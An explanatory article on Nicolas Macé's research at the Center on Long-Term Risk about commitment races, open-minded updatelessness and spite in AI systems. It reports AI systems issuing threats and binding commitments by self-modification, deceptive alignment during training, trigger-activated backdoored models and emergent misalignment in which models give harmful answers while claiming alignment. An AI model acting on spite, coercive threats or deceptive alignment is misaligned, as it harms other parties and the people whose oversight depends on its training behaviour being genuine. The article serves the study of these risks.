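# Nicolas Macé on open-minded updatelessness and bargaining among AI systems

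## Macé's path from physics to AI conflict, and the problem of early commitments

Nicolas Macé, a former theoretical physicist, has written with colleagues from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) about how advanced AI systems might bargain, commit to plans and come into conflict. Three of his joint publications concern different points where such bargaining could go wrong. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 10 July 2023) is a post about what an agent should do about a commitment when it thinks of something it had never considered. A second 2023 post, by Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, covers how to keep AI systems from valuing harm to others for its own sake. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), a paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, deals with limiting the damage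 when bargaining fails.

### From disordered matter to conflict research

Macé's early papers are about matter that lacks the regular order of a crystal. At Orsay, near Paris, Macé, Jagannathan and Piéchon (2016) studied a one-dimensional model of a quasicrystal in *Fractal dimensions of the wavefunctions and local spectral measures*. By 2018 he was in Toulouse, working on disordered quantum systems. A system of many interacting particles normally settles into thermal equilibrium, but strong enough disorder can prevent this, an effect called many-body localization. In *Multifractal Scalings across the Many-Body Localization Transition*, Macé, Alet and Laflorencie (2018) examined how widely a quantum state spreads over its possible configurations on either side of that transition. Their calculations for chains of up to 24 spins suggested that states spread over all the configurations when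 disorder is weak, but cover a shrinking share of them as the chain grows once localization sets in.

Macé came to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) through its 2021 summer research fellowship, and CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists him among fourteen fellows. His physics work tailed off slowly. *Superfluidity vs prethermalisation in a nonlinear Floquet system* (Mu, Macé and colleagues, 2022) still listed his Toulouse address. By the end of 2022 he belonged to CLR's Causes of Conflict group, which Clifton led. An old CLR staff page describes his subject there as the mechanisms behind cooperation and conflict. The 2025 AAMAS paper lists his affiliation as CLR in London. CLR's *Team* page, in a copy from 20 November 2026, no longer includes him among the staff and lists him only as a 2021 fellow.

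The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity that has been based in London since late 2019. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) gives its goal as reducing "s-risks", meaning futures in which a significant fraction of all sentient beings are stuck in intense suffering. CLR thinks powerful AI would most likely be involved in any such outcome, and in 2022 it put most of its research effort into preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. This work differs somewhat from alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, because two well-aligned systems with different principals could still fight each other. CLR's researchers also hoped that even a badly aligned system might be nudged into bargaining cooperatively.

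In a review of 2023 written as CLR's executive director, Clifton said that many researchers in the area saw "commitment races" as a potentially important driver of AI conflict, though nobody had a precise account of how these races would lead to conflict. Most of CLR's work on that question is private, and *Open-minded updatelessness* is one of the few public documents from it.

### Chicken and the race to commit

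In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). The following payoffs are close to the ones Macé and colleagues use. If both dare, they crash and each loses 10 points. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other loses nothing. If both swerve, each loses half a point.

A driver does best to dare if the other is sure to swerve, and to swerve if the other is sure to dare. So the game has two stable outcomes in which one driver wins outright, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other. With these numbers, daring is the better choice only for a driver who thinks the chance of the other daring is below one in nineteen.

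Suppose one driver pulls out the steering wheel and throws it out the window. Having fewer options leaves that driver better off, because the other must now choose between losing 1 by swerving and losing 10 in a crash, and so swerves. This works only if the act is irreversible, since a driver who could still turn is only bluffing, and if the other driver sees it in time. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

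Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead researcher at CLR until early 2022, argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that this pattern is general. He considered agents that choose purely by expected consequences and so do not care how their present options came about. He called these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats, however unfair, when they expect resisting to lead to a worse outcome. In everyday life reputation keeps both tendencies in check, since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect the same demand tomorrow. But where the stakes are high enough, or reputation weak enough, the agent that commits first can dictate terms to the one that commits later.

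Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, so being "first" depends mainly on whether an agent's own commitment is already in place when it works out what the other has committed to. An agent that works out its rival's commitment before making its own commitment is second, even if the rival hasn't done anything yet. This makes thinking risky, because each step of reasoning about the other side may reveal a reason to back down.

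In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, so it commits early, when it knows less and has not thought enough. As a group, the agents would do better to learn about the world and one another before committing.

One objection is that any system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the problem. Kokotajlo replied that foreseeing it does not remove the incentive to commit early, because an agent that waits to find the wisest commitment lets others commit first. Another objection is that brutal threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare in human society. The reply was that people are bad at binding themselves for life, whereas an AI system could do it by altering its own code, and that an AI bully might be harder to punish than a human one. These arguments about incentives are not based on any observed case. Kokotajlo described the post's claims as "vaguely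 stated and weakly held" and was not certain that the problem was a big one.

No one has solved the problem since. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), started from the idea that an agent can easily resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower hope that, if the two commitments clash only slightly, the proposed method could keep the clash from growing into a disaster. Refusing to simulate the other side does protect an agent from pressure, but two agents that both refuse can bind themselves to incompatible commitments without knowing it.

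### Updateless agents

Throwing out a steering wheel commits a driver in one game. An agent could make a similar commitment for all its games by becoming *updateless*, which means following the plan that looked best from its starting beliefs, even after it has learned more. Most agents are "updateful", which means they choose whatever is best given what has happened so far.

The difference shows up when others can predict what an agent will do. Macé and colleagues use a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first, knowing exactly how the second driver, Alice, will respond to either move. Alice sees the predictor's move before making her own. If she is updateful and sees the predictor dare, she swerves, because swerving loses her 1 and daring would lose her 10. The predictor foresees this, so it dares and wins.

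An updateless Alice chooses between whole plans before anything has happened, and takes into account how the predictor will reply to each.

| Alice's plan | Predictor's best reply | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve whatever the predictor does | Dare | −1 |
| Dare if the predictor swerves, swerve if the predictor dares | Dare | −1 |
| Swerve if the predictor swerves, dare if the predictor dares | Swerve | −½ |
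| Dare whatever the predictor does | Swerve | 0 |

The last plan is the best, so Alice adopts it and would stick to it even if she saw the predictor dare. Sticking to it would be a terrible idea at that point, but because she would do it, the predictor swerves and she never faces that situation. Her advantage comes entirely from the predictor knowing what kind of agent she is. If she were secretly updateless, she would gain nothing and might well crash.

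A commitment race therefore gives agents a reason to become updateless early. Kokotajlo describes going updateless as like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo also recalled resolving to be updateless from then on after first hearing of the idea, and being glad years later that such a resolution could not actually bind. An AI system that can rewrite itself might be able to make the resolution binding. Its plan will be only as good as the beliefs it started from, and in a race it will have formed those beliefs with very little thought. Committing early also helps only against opponents who are still willing to adjust. If two updateless agents each have a plan that assumes the other will give way, neither will yield, like two drivers who have both thrown out their steering wheels.

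### How capable agents end up with incompatible demands

It may seem odd that two very capable agents would end up in a crash, since both would prefer almost any deal. Economists would say the crash is not *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that at least one agent could be made better off without making the other worse off.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give a small example called the Scheduling Game. Two people send AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants name the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and a mismatch is worth nothing to either. Meeting in slot 3 is inefficient, because moving to slot 1 would help the first person without hurting the second. Slots 1 and 2 are both efficient. Efficiency therefore rules out a mismatch and slot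 3, but it doesn't settle the choice between slots 1 and 2, which is the only thing the two people disagree about. Bargaining problems generally have several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently.

Differing beliefs are enough to prevent the meeting. Suppose each assistant is a program that can read the other's code before naming a slot, so neither can bluff. Each side thinks it may be facing a program that yields to an unconditional demand and otherwise insists on its own favourite slot. The best response to such a program is an unconditional demand, "always slot 1" from the first side and "always slot 2" from the second. If the only other possibility is an opponent that never yields, demanding is worth 3 times the probability of facing the yielding program, while giving in is worth a certain 1, so demanding is better whenever that probability is above one in three. Both sides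 therefore submit their demands, and the meeting never happens.

Both sides reasoned correctly from their own beliefs, but those beliefs happened to be wrong about the other side. Agents that start from different priors (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) may form incompatible expectations of each other, and reading each other's code can't help once both programs are fixed.

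Agents can also clash because they have different ideas of a fair deal. Kokotajlo imagined two artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with roughly human ability or better in every domain) that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Both are textbook rules for dividing the gains from a deal, and each follows from a short list of sensible-looking axioms. Nash's rule picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

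Suppose two parties must share ten units, and the second has no use for more than six. Nash's rule gives five to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 6.25 to the first party and 3.75 to the second, so that each gets 62.5 per cent of the most it could use. If the first party has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the second to Nash's, they will insist on 6.25 and 5, which add up to 11.25 units. Each will consider the other's demand unfair and carry out its punishment. If the rules were swapped, they would not fight, and 1.25 units would go unclaimed. Whether they fight therefore depends on which reasonable rule each happened to adopt first. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers called this "normative disagreement" and presented a paper on it at two machine-learning workshops in 2021.

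An agent that knows both rules can at least estimate how likely it is to meet each one and leave some room in its demand. Macé and colleagues worried that an early AGI might commit itself before it had even thought of the other side's notion of fairness, and so without assigning that notion any probability.

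## Open-minded updatelessness: when to revise a commitment

When an updateless agent meets a kind of opponent it had never considered, it can keep to its original plan or follow the plan it would have chosen if it had considered such opponents from the start. Macé and colleagues favour the second option, and most of their post is about its drawbacks.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

A person playing a board game may be uncertain whether an opponent holds a strong card. They have a probability for each possibility and can adjust it as evidence comes in. The player may also be unaware of one of the rules, in which case they have never wondered whether it applies and have no probability to adjust. Finding out about the rule halfway through the game is *awareness growth*.

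Bayesian conditionalization, the usual way of revising beliefs, can't accommodate a possibility the agent hadn't considered. It removes the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one again. A comment under the post by Macé and colleagues gives an example. An agent has only ever considered X and Y, so it is certain that one of them is true. Then it thinks of a third possibility, Z. Conditionalization never lowers a certainty, so the agent has to stay certain of "X or Y" and give Z a probability of zero. Later evidence for Z won't help, because scaling up zero gives zero. The agent needs a new prior over X, Y and Z.

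### Closed and open minds

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps its original plan, so nobody can change that plan by telling it things. But the plan may have left out something important, and sometimes it gives no usable instruction, for instance when the newly discovered rule forbids the agent's intended move. Macé and colleagues think this last problem is fairly minor, since the agent could take the nearest permitted action or be open-minded only in those cases.

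An agent has *open-minded priors* if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at "time 0", the moment whose standpoint it took when it became updateless. An open-minded agent first revises its prior this way, then looks for the plan that would have been best at time 0 under the new prior, excluding plans that conflict with what it has already done. Macé and colleagues call such an agent *ex-ante optimal open-minded updateless* (EA-OMU), where "ex ante" means judged beforehand.

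Such an agent is still updateless, because it asks what it should have committed to, and its answer changes only because it can now think of more possibilities. A commenter pointed out a similar proposal in Chris Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences*, where the agent estimates its initial beliefs and follows the plan that is best according to them.

### Alice and the crazy predictor

In Chicken against a predictor who could foresee her response, Alice's best plan was always to dare. Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy", meaning that they dare whatever Alice's plan is. Let *p* be the prior probability that Alice gives to facing one. Two plans are worth comparing:

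| Alice's plan | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected payoff | At p = 1/2 | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares, otherwise dare | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A normal predictor swerves against the first plan and dares against the second, so Alice loses a point with the second plan even when her opponent is normal. Swerving is better when 10*p* is more than 1, so Alice should plan to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

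That is ordinary uncertainty. In the case the authors care about, Alice starts out unaware that crazy predictors could exist. She knows only the normal type, plans to dare always, and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Then the predictor dares. Bayes' rule is no use to her here, because she gave this event a probability of zero and the rule would have her divide by it. Macé and colleagues assume that the sight of the daring predictor makes her think of the crazy type. (She might have thought of something else, such as that her eyes had deceived her.)

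A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An open-minded Alice first asks what prior she should have had. If she accepts the principle of indifference, which treats all possibilities as equally likely, she gives each type a probability of 1/2. Under that prior, always daring would have had an expected payoff of −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. The authors call this prior unrealistic. Alice might do better to consider which evolutionary processes could have produced her opponent and how often they would produce one that always dares.

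Suppose this leads her to a prior of 0.05 instead. Always daring would have been worth −0.5, which beats −1, so she keeps her original plan and dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so a predictor who dares against this plan must be crazy. The result is uncomfortable because Alice is driving into a crash she can see coming. An updateful driver would swerve, but open-minded Alice doesn't, because at the outset a one-in-twenty chance of losing 10 was a smaller expected loss than losing 1 for certain.

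### What an open mind costs

The normal predictor also knows all this. If Alice's new prior would be 1/2, it can dare, knowing that seeing this will make her aware of the crazy type and that she will then swerve. She gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the normal predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* by awareness growth when two conditions hold. First, some type of adversary does best by making the agent aware of something. Second, against that type, the plan the agent now prefers is worth strictly less than its old plan, with both valued by the agent's new beliefs. Alice meets both conditions whenever her new prior on the crazy type is above 1/10.

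One option is an *unexploitable open-minded updateless* (UE-OMU) agent, which behaves like an EA-OMU agent unless revising its plan would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only the plans that it accepted before its awareness grew. It therefore always dares in this game. Alice gets 0 against the normal predictor, which swerves, but she crashes and loses 10 if the predictor is crazy.

No rule for choosing plans can be both optimal and unexploitable in every case, as this game proves. When *p* is above 1/10, the only plan that is best by Alice's new prior lets a normal predictor exploit her, and she considers the only unexploitable plan worse. Below 1/10, the conflict disappears and both kinds of open-minded agent dare.

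The authors prefer EA-OMU because it gives Alice a higher expected payoff under her new prior. Swerving saves her 9 points against a crazy predictor and loses her 1 against a normal one. At *p* = 1/2, that is an expected saving of 4.5 against an expected loss of 0.5, so she would have to give up 4 points on average to make sure she is never exploited. If she endorses her new prior and won't accept a plan that is worse by its lights, she has to accept being exploited now and then. This seems right as far as it goes, though it relies heavily on that new prior, which somebody else's move has just prompted her to form.

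### Objections in the comment thread

A commenter, Dagon, objected that commitment races are adversarial, so any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. In ordinary Chicken, Alice is worse off being able to back out if her opponent commits in the meantime. Dagon also saw no need to revise priors. On this view, Alice should estimate the mix of opponents she might face, including crazy ones, and then decide whether to commit. She also can't expect to become more suspicious later, because a rational agent that expects its belief to rise should have raised it already.

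A co-author of Macé's replied that Alice does lose value to exploiters, but not expected value under the prior she thinks she should have had. The co-author agreed that she should give some probability to a catch-all, the possibility that all her specific hypotheses are wrong, and that this might make her commit less rashly. But it still wouldn't tell her what to do once she thought of a specific new hypothesis. And an agent that has never conceived of crazy opponents can't be expecting to meet more of them.

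The reply answers Dagon's main point, because Dagon's calculation needs a complete list of opponents and Alice's list was incomplete. But Dagon also remarked that a "crazy" opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who managed to commit first. Macé and his coauthors nearly agree. They count predictors who dare by mistake as crazy, and they suggest that a more realistic case would be an opponent committed to a principle of fairness that Alice never thought of. If so, *p* is roughly the chance that the other side has already bound itself. In a commitment race, that chance could easily be more than one in ten, and it would depend on how the other side expects Alice to respond.

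The next objection builds on this point and came from a commenter who mentions having written the original post on commitment races, and who must therefore be Kokotajlo. If everyone is open-minded and updateless, each agent can change the others' priors by acting in a way they had not imagined. So an agent has a reason to commit to outlandish strategies and let the others find out, since the others will revise their priors and conclude that they should have planned to give in. The agents would again be racing to commit, this time to shape what the others become aware of.

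The author answered that the post already admits this exploitability, and that it leaves Alice no worse off than full awareness would. If she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. Others therefore gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know at the outset. Kokotajlo asked how this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitability, where someone threatens you because they have learned that you give in to threats.

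The first part of the answer holds in the example. An Alice who knew both types from the start and put 1/2 on each would also lose a point to a normal predictor, so open-mindedness adds no new weakness there. The second part is harder to accept, because an adversary can choose which new possibility to reveal. Suppose there are twenty types of predictor, of which one always dares and the other nineteen behave like the normal one. If Alice knows about all twenty and spreads her probability evenly, she puts 0.05 on the crazy type and dares. If she knows only the normal type and somebody shows her the crazy one, she puts 1/2 on it by the same principle and swerves. She then gets −1, while the plan she would have chosen with full awareness is worth −0.5, so she would not have wanted to learn about the crazy type on its own. A better principle for setting priors might avoid this, but the answer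 depends on having one.

The answer also doesn't show that the race goes away. The game has one predictor, fully aware from the start, and one agent whose awareness can grow. In a commitment race, both sides are trying to commit, and either may be unaware of something relevant. Macé and colleagues don't model that case. Kokotajlo did allow that the problem might be somewhat milder if agents ignored evidence about events but still learned from reasoning.

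Kokotajlo also doubted whether an agent can separate what it has learned from experience from what it has learned by reasoning. The author took this to be about mathematics and logic. Suppose an agent becomes aware of a mathematical claim and learns a proof of it at the same moment. To be open-minded and updateless about the claim, it would have to decide what probability it should have given the claim before it had the proof, and nobody knows how to assign such *logical priors*. The author accepted this but said it was a problem for every decision theory that uses logical priors. Another commenter thought such problems should take priority, since so much depends on them.

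### Where the new prior comes from

Macé and colleagues treat a theory of priors as an input to their model and do not supply one. In an appendix, they discuss the best-known partial answer, *reverse Bayesianism*, under which an agent keeps the ratios between its old probabilities when it adds a new possibility. If it gave A 0.6 and B 0.4 and now wants to give 0.5 to a new possibility, A drops to 0.3 and B to 0.2. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. That is the only number that matters in the Chicken game, so reverse Bayesianism does not help Alice.

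Mahtani, and separately Steele and Stefánsson, argued in 2021 that even the part about ratios can't be a general rule, because a new possibility may affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose a detective suspects the butler and the cook equally. If the detective then thinks for the first time of a hidden passage from the kitchen, that is some reason to suspect the cook more.

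The authors would like agents to have principles that give a prior over any set of possibilities, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, and to be able to improve those principles through reflection. They concede that applying such principles would often take too much computation.

### Later arguments

Martín Soto discussed open-minded updatelessness with CLR researchers and was not convinced that it removes the basic difficulty (*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, 2024). An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to that information, but others can use the same dependence to steer it. No general rule separates safe information from unsafe, because each agent has to judge by its own prior. Soto read open-minded updatelessness as a search for partial commitments that look good given what people now know about game theory, but noted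 that this reading was disputed. Alice's game seems to support Soto's doubt, because she can avoid the crash only by giving the normal predictor a way to steer her.

Abram Demski was more favourable. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) argues that updateless decision theory (UDT), the best-known theory of this kind, has trouble learning. In one example, a being called Omega flips a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. Before the flip, a plan to pay is worth $4,950 on average. But suppose the coin lands tails and Omega comes back every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of that same flip. An agent following UDT never stops paying, because its prior still assigns heads a probability of one half.

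Demski's other example is Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone who behaves updatefully. An agent whose prior gave this world a 50 per cent chance would keep behaving updatefully on Earth to please lizards that don't exist. An agent has to start with a broad prior to learn about the world, and a broad prior will contain a lot of such nonsense. Demski considered a rule under which the agent stays updateless about recent evidence but eventually updates on every piece of it, and so stops paying Omega. Demski didn't endorse this rule as a true requirement of rationality. Demski's deeper argument was that people don't know which prior is the right one to be updateless with, so they should keep revising it as they find out.

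This takes open-mindedness further than Alice's game does. An agent could have thought of the lizards from the start but given them too much weight, in which case its awareness hasn't grown. This case fits better with Macé and his coauthors' wish to let agents revise their principles for setting priors.

In November 2025 Demski turned part of this into a specific proposal, *Geometric UDT*. Suppose an AI system thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and each set of values applies to what happens in both possible worlds. Rainbows are slightly easier to make, so a world full of rainbows scores 100 and a world full of puppies scores 90. Making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 95 on average, while making rainbows regardless is worth 100. An updateless system would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

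Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Each is guaranteed what an updateful system would have given it, and the system then maximizes the product of their gains above that level, as in Nash's bargaining rule. Making only rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, so the rule excludes that policy. The method fails when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can't rise above zero, and the system has no reason to prefer a change even if it would help every other hypothesis. The method also starts from a fixed list of hypotheses, so it can't handle one that nobody had thought of.

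In mid-2026 the LessWrong tag for the idea listed only Demski's two posts and the original by Macé and colleagues.

### When an agent would close its mind

Macé and colleagues think an agent that has been open-minded so far would choose to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness takes more computation, if the agent fears that open-mindedness will lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others treat closed-minded agents differently. For instance, a closed-minded plan may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

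In the Chicken game, a normal predictor swerves for a closed-minded Alice but dares against an open-minded Alice whose new prior would be above 1/10. An agent that expects mostly normal opponents in a commitment race might well decide to close its mind early, before it has thought of the possibilities that would have changed its plan. To analyse that choice properly, one would have to model what an agent believes about beliefs it can't yet form, and the post's framework doesn't do this. Macé and his coauthors say they might write a follow-up on this. They also hope the work will eventually lead to concrete advice for the people who oversee AGI systems, but the post gives none.

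## Spite in AI systems: how it could arise and whether training can prevent it

In their post *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (26 September 2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it values frustrating other agents' preferences for its own sake. A spiteful driver might head into a crash because it hurts the other driver, whereas an updateless driver who heads into a crash does so because an earlier plan required it.

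Spiteful agents can be of three kinds. A generally spiteful agent wants to harm others whoever they are, which is thought to be rare in humans. A vengeful agent wants to harm those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm, and people everywhere have some desire of this kind. The third kind wants to harm members of a particular group, as in many historical genocides. Spite differs slightly from sadism, since a sadist wants others to suffer, while a spiteful agent wants them not to get what they want, whether or not they suffer.

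An agent that punishes cheats only to discourage cheating isn't spiteful, but it can be hard to tell apart from a vengeful one. An updateless agent may carry out a punishment after it is too late to deter anyone, because its policy of punishing was meant to deter cheating in the first place. One difference is that such an agent has no reason to punish somebody who could not have foreseen the policy, whereas a vengeful agent would still want to. Macé and colleagues say that, in principle, people might want AI systems to have updateless punishment policies, but that it may be difficult to train systems to have them.

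### Why spite would make catastrophe likelier

Spite makes an agent more willing to fight. Suppose a driver in Chicken gets half a point of satisfaction from every point the other driver loses. A crash then feels like a loss of 5 instead of 10, and making the other driver swerve is worth half a point instead of nothing. Daring is now the better choice whenever the chance that the other driver dares is below 3 in 19, up from 1 in 19 without spite.

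The authors worry about such fights mainly when at least one of the AI systems cares about what humans want, because otherwise human preferences would count for little whoever won. Spite could also stop well-meaning systems from forming alliances against dangerous ones. A spiteful agent may even do harm without a conflict, simply because it wants to.

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent will generally try to preserve them, so they should outlast its habits. If developers could make a system less spiteful early on, the change might last even if they failed to give it the goals they intended. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, an earlier plan for CLR's experiments, Taylor explains why this work matters most for misaligned systems. An aligned system would try to get rid of its own spite if its operator disliked spite, and an operator who liked spite would be reluctant to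 train it away.

### Four routes to a spiteful system

Spite can work as a commitment device, which is the link to commitment races. Raise the satisfaction in the Chicken example to a full point for every point the other driver loses. Against someone sure to dare, the spiteful driver loses 1 by swerving but breaks even in a crash, and so dares no matter what. An ordinary opponent who can see this will swerve. Counted in ordinary points, the spiteful driver then scores 0, and training that keeps the best scorers will keep the spite. (Two such drivers would crash, so spite pays less as it becomes more common.)

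Spite can be a strategic device and also something an agent values for its own sake. Indirect evolutionary game theory, a branch of economics, explains how: agents pursue whatever they happen to want, while selection acts on how well they do as a result. A spiteful agent just wants its opponent to lose, with no strategic aim, but selection favours this only if opponents can observe what the agent wants.

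Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, meaning that harming others raises an agent's score even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. Suppose an agent with 10 points faces a rival with 13, and can either add 2 points to its own score or take 5 from the rival's. Adding 2 leaves it behind, at 12 to 13, while taking 5 puts it ahead, at 10 to 8. Developers who keep whichever agent ranks first would therefore reward the harm, whereas selecting by absolute score would reward the agent for adding to its own points. Ranking doesn't always favour harm, since an agent that could add 4 points would win without harming its rival, but in a zero-sum game one side's loss is always the other's gain.

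A system may also learn spite from people. If it learns by imitating a human who retaliates even when there is nothing to gain, a spiteful goal fits the data well. Subtler errors in the data could also encourage spite. For instance, human negotiators often overestimate how much the other side's gain is their own loss.

The fourth route to spite is faulty generalization, where a system learns something useful in training and then applies it too widely. Human revenge may be an example. Deterrence probably helps explain why vengefulness evolved, but a 2019 review found that people setting a punishment care more about matching the offence than about preventing another one. People also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

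Something similar could happen in AI training through a *grim trigger*, a policy of cooperating until the first betrayal and punishing forever after. If every agent in training adopts this policy, no agent betrays another and the punishment never happens, so training can't correct it even if it is excessive. A plain desire to hurt defectors may also be simpler for a system to learn than working out how much punishment would deter them.

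### What developers could change

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to how developers score AI systems and what they train them on:

- give agents some reward for benefiting others;
- search for inputs that provoke conflict, and penalize spiteful responses to them;
- where models compete with one another, select them by absolute rather than relative performance;
- replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method such as debate (in which AI systems argue against each other) needs the contest;
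- remove games like Chicken, where one side's boldness makes boldness less profitable for the other;
- tell the people who provide demonstrations how to handle conflicts, and filter spiteful examples out of the data.

Some of these measures appeal largely because they look easy to implement, but a developer would still want proof that they don't make the system less capable. Penalizing spiteful responses also requires recognizing them, and good tests for spite reportedly don't yet exist. A crude penalty might remove deterrence as well, leaving a system that never punishes anyone. Taylor raised the opposite worry, that training a model to resist exploitation could make it too punitive.

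A commenter on the post pointed out that human evolution is a good comparison only if training includes competition between agents, which language model training lacked at the time. Researchers have since begun to add such competition. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on zero-sum games to improve reasoning, and the language agents in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) play two-player conversation games with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Macé and colleagues said they would take the risk of spite more seriously if developers looked likely to train systems this way.

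### Would a less spiteful AI get worse deals?

If rivals fear a spiteful AI, they may offer it better terms. Making an aligned AI less spiteful could therefore make it easier for misaligned competitors to exploit it and the people it serves.

The authors expect this effect to be fairly small. Rivals may not know what shaped the AI's preferences, or may have already committed themselves and so won't respond to the change. And if the changes matter mostly where alignment has failed, the AI that becomes easier to exploit will probably be a misaligned one, and humans lose nothing when it gets a bad deal. Overall, they think reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

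Spite is useful as a commitment device only when rivals can see it, so this route mostly doesn't lead to hidden spite. When rivals can see the spite, the danger of worse deals remains. The argument about what rivals know fits the other three routes better, since a system can pick up spite from a ranking rule or from human data without anyone noticing. It could also apply to a system that trained among opponents who could read its preferences and later faced rivals who couldn't.

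### Shaping the goals of a system that ends up misaligned

The plan depends on developers being able to make a system less spiteful even when they fail to control its goals more generally. Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how training forms goals, which differ in *path-dependence*, or how much the end result depends on what happens earlier in training.

If training is highly path-dependent, a system starts out with a collection of rough motivations that help it earn reward, and these later develop into a fairly coherent goal. By then the system understands its own training, and it performs well so that it will be deployed and can pursue that goal. Developers would have to keep motivations such as "harm others in these circumstances" out of the early collection. This requires predicting which motivations a given kind of training produces and how spiteful the resulting goal will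 be.

The authors say they might give up on this approach if researchers learned that neural networks don't form motivations about other agents' preferences even after long training among other agents, or that motivations to harm never survive into the final goal. Either discovery would be good news, since spite would then be much less likely to arise. It would be worse to find that early motivations do shape the final goal, but in ways nobody can predict.

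With low path-dependence, the order of events in training hardly matters, and the outcome depends on which behaviour scores best and on the network's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendency to learn some solutions rather than others. Developers could then reduce spite by choosing a less adversarial training objective, even one that was wrong in other ways. This requires the system to adopt some natural version of the objective as its own goal and keep to it in new situations. It fails if the inductive biases favour *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with some other goal behaves well in training for strategic reasons. A spiteful system and a harmless one could then score the same, so changing the objective would not favour the harmless one.

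Macé and colleagues are not confident that either version will work. They argue only that nothing known about alignment strongly rules it out. Stastny's (2025) talk, *Plan B: Training LLMs to fail less severely*, addressed the same general problem of giving AI systems better properties when they may remain misaligned. Taylor describes an experiment in which Stastny used models that produce a hateful phrase, in capitals or in lower case, when they see a trigger. The experiment tested whether training a model to write only in lower case, without ever showing it the trigger, would also change how it wrote the hateful phrase. Such a change would not make the model less spiteful, but it would show that developers can influence behaviour that they can't train directly.

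### Evidence from people and language models

Another commenter questioned whether spite should be treated separately from other "dark traits". In a sample of 1,261 people described by Moshagen and colleagues in 2018, spitefulness correlated strongly with psychopathy (0.74) and with sadism and Machiavellianism (0.59 each). If these traits also cluster in AI systems, training that reduces or encourages one may do the same to the others. But people's traits may cluster for evolutionary reasons that don't apply to machines.

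Experiments on language models suggest that some bad traits develop together. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, which suggests that the model was learning what kind of character would write it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later versions that used bad medical or financial advice, and reports that some apparent cures only hide the problem until a prompt resembles the original training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that four unrelated kinds of bad training drew on one internal pattern that existed before fine-tuning, and that blocking this pattern during training prevented the wider misbehaviour. The resulting character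 is not always consistent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found models that gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. These results make the fourth route more plausible, but they don't test for spite. Writing bad code is not a competitive game, and researchers often measure malice from text alone. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), for example, scores answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they are, but a high score doesn't show that a model would give up anything to hurt a rival.

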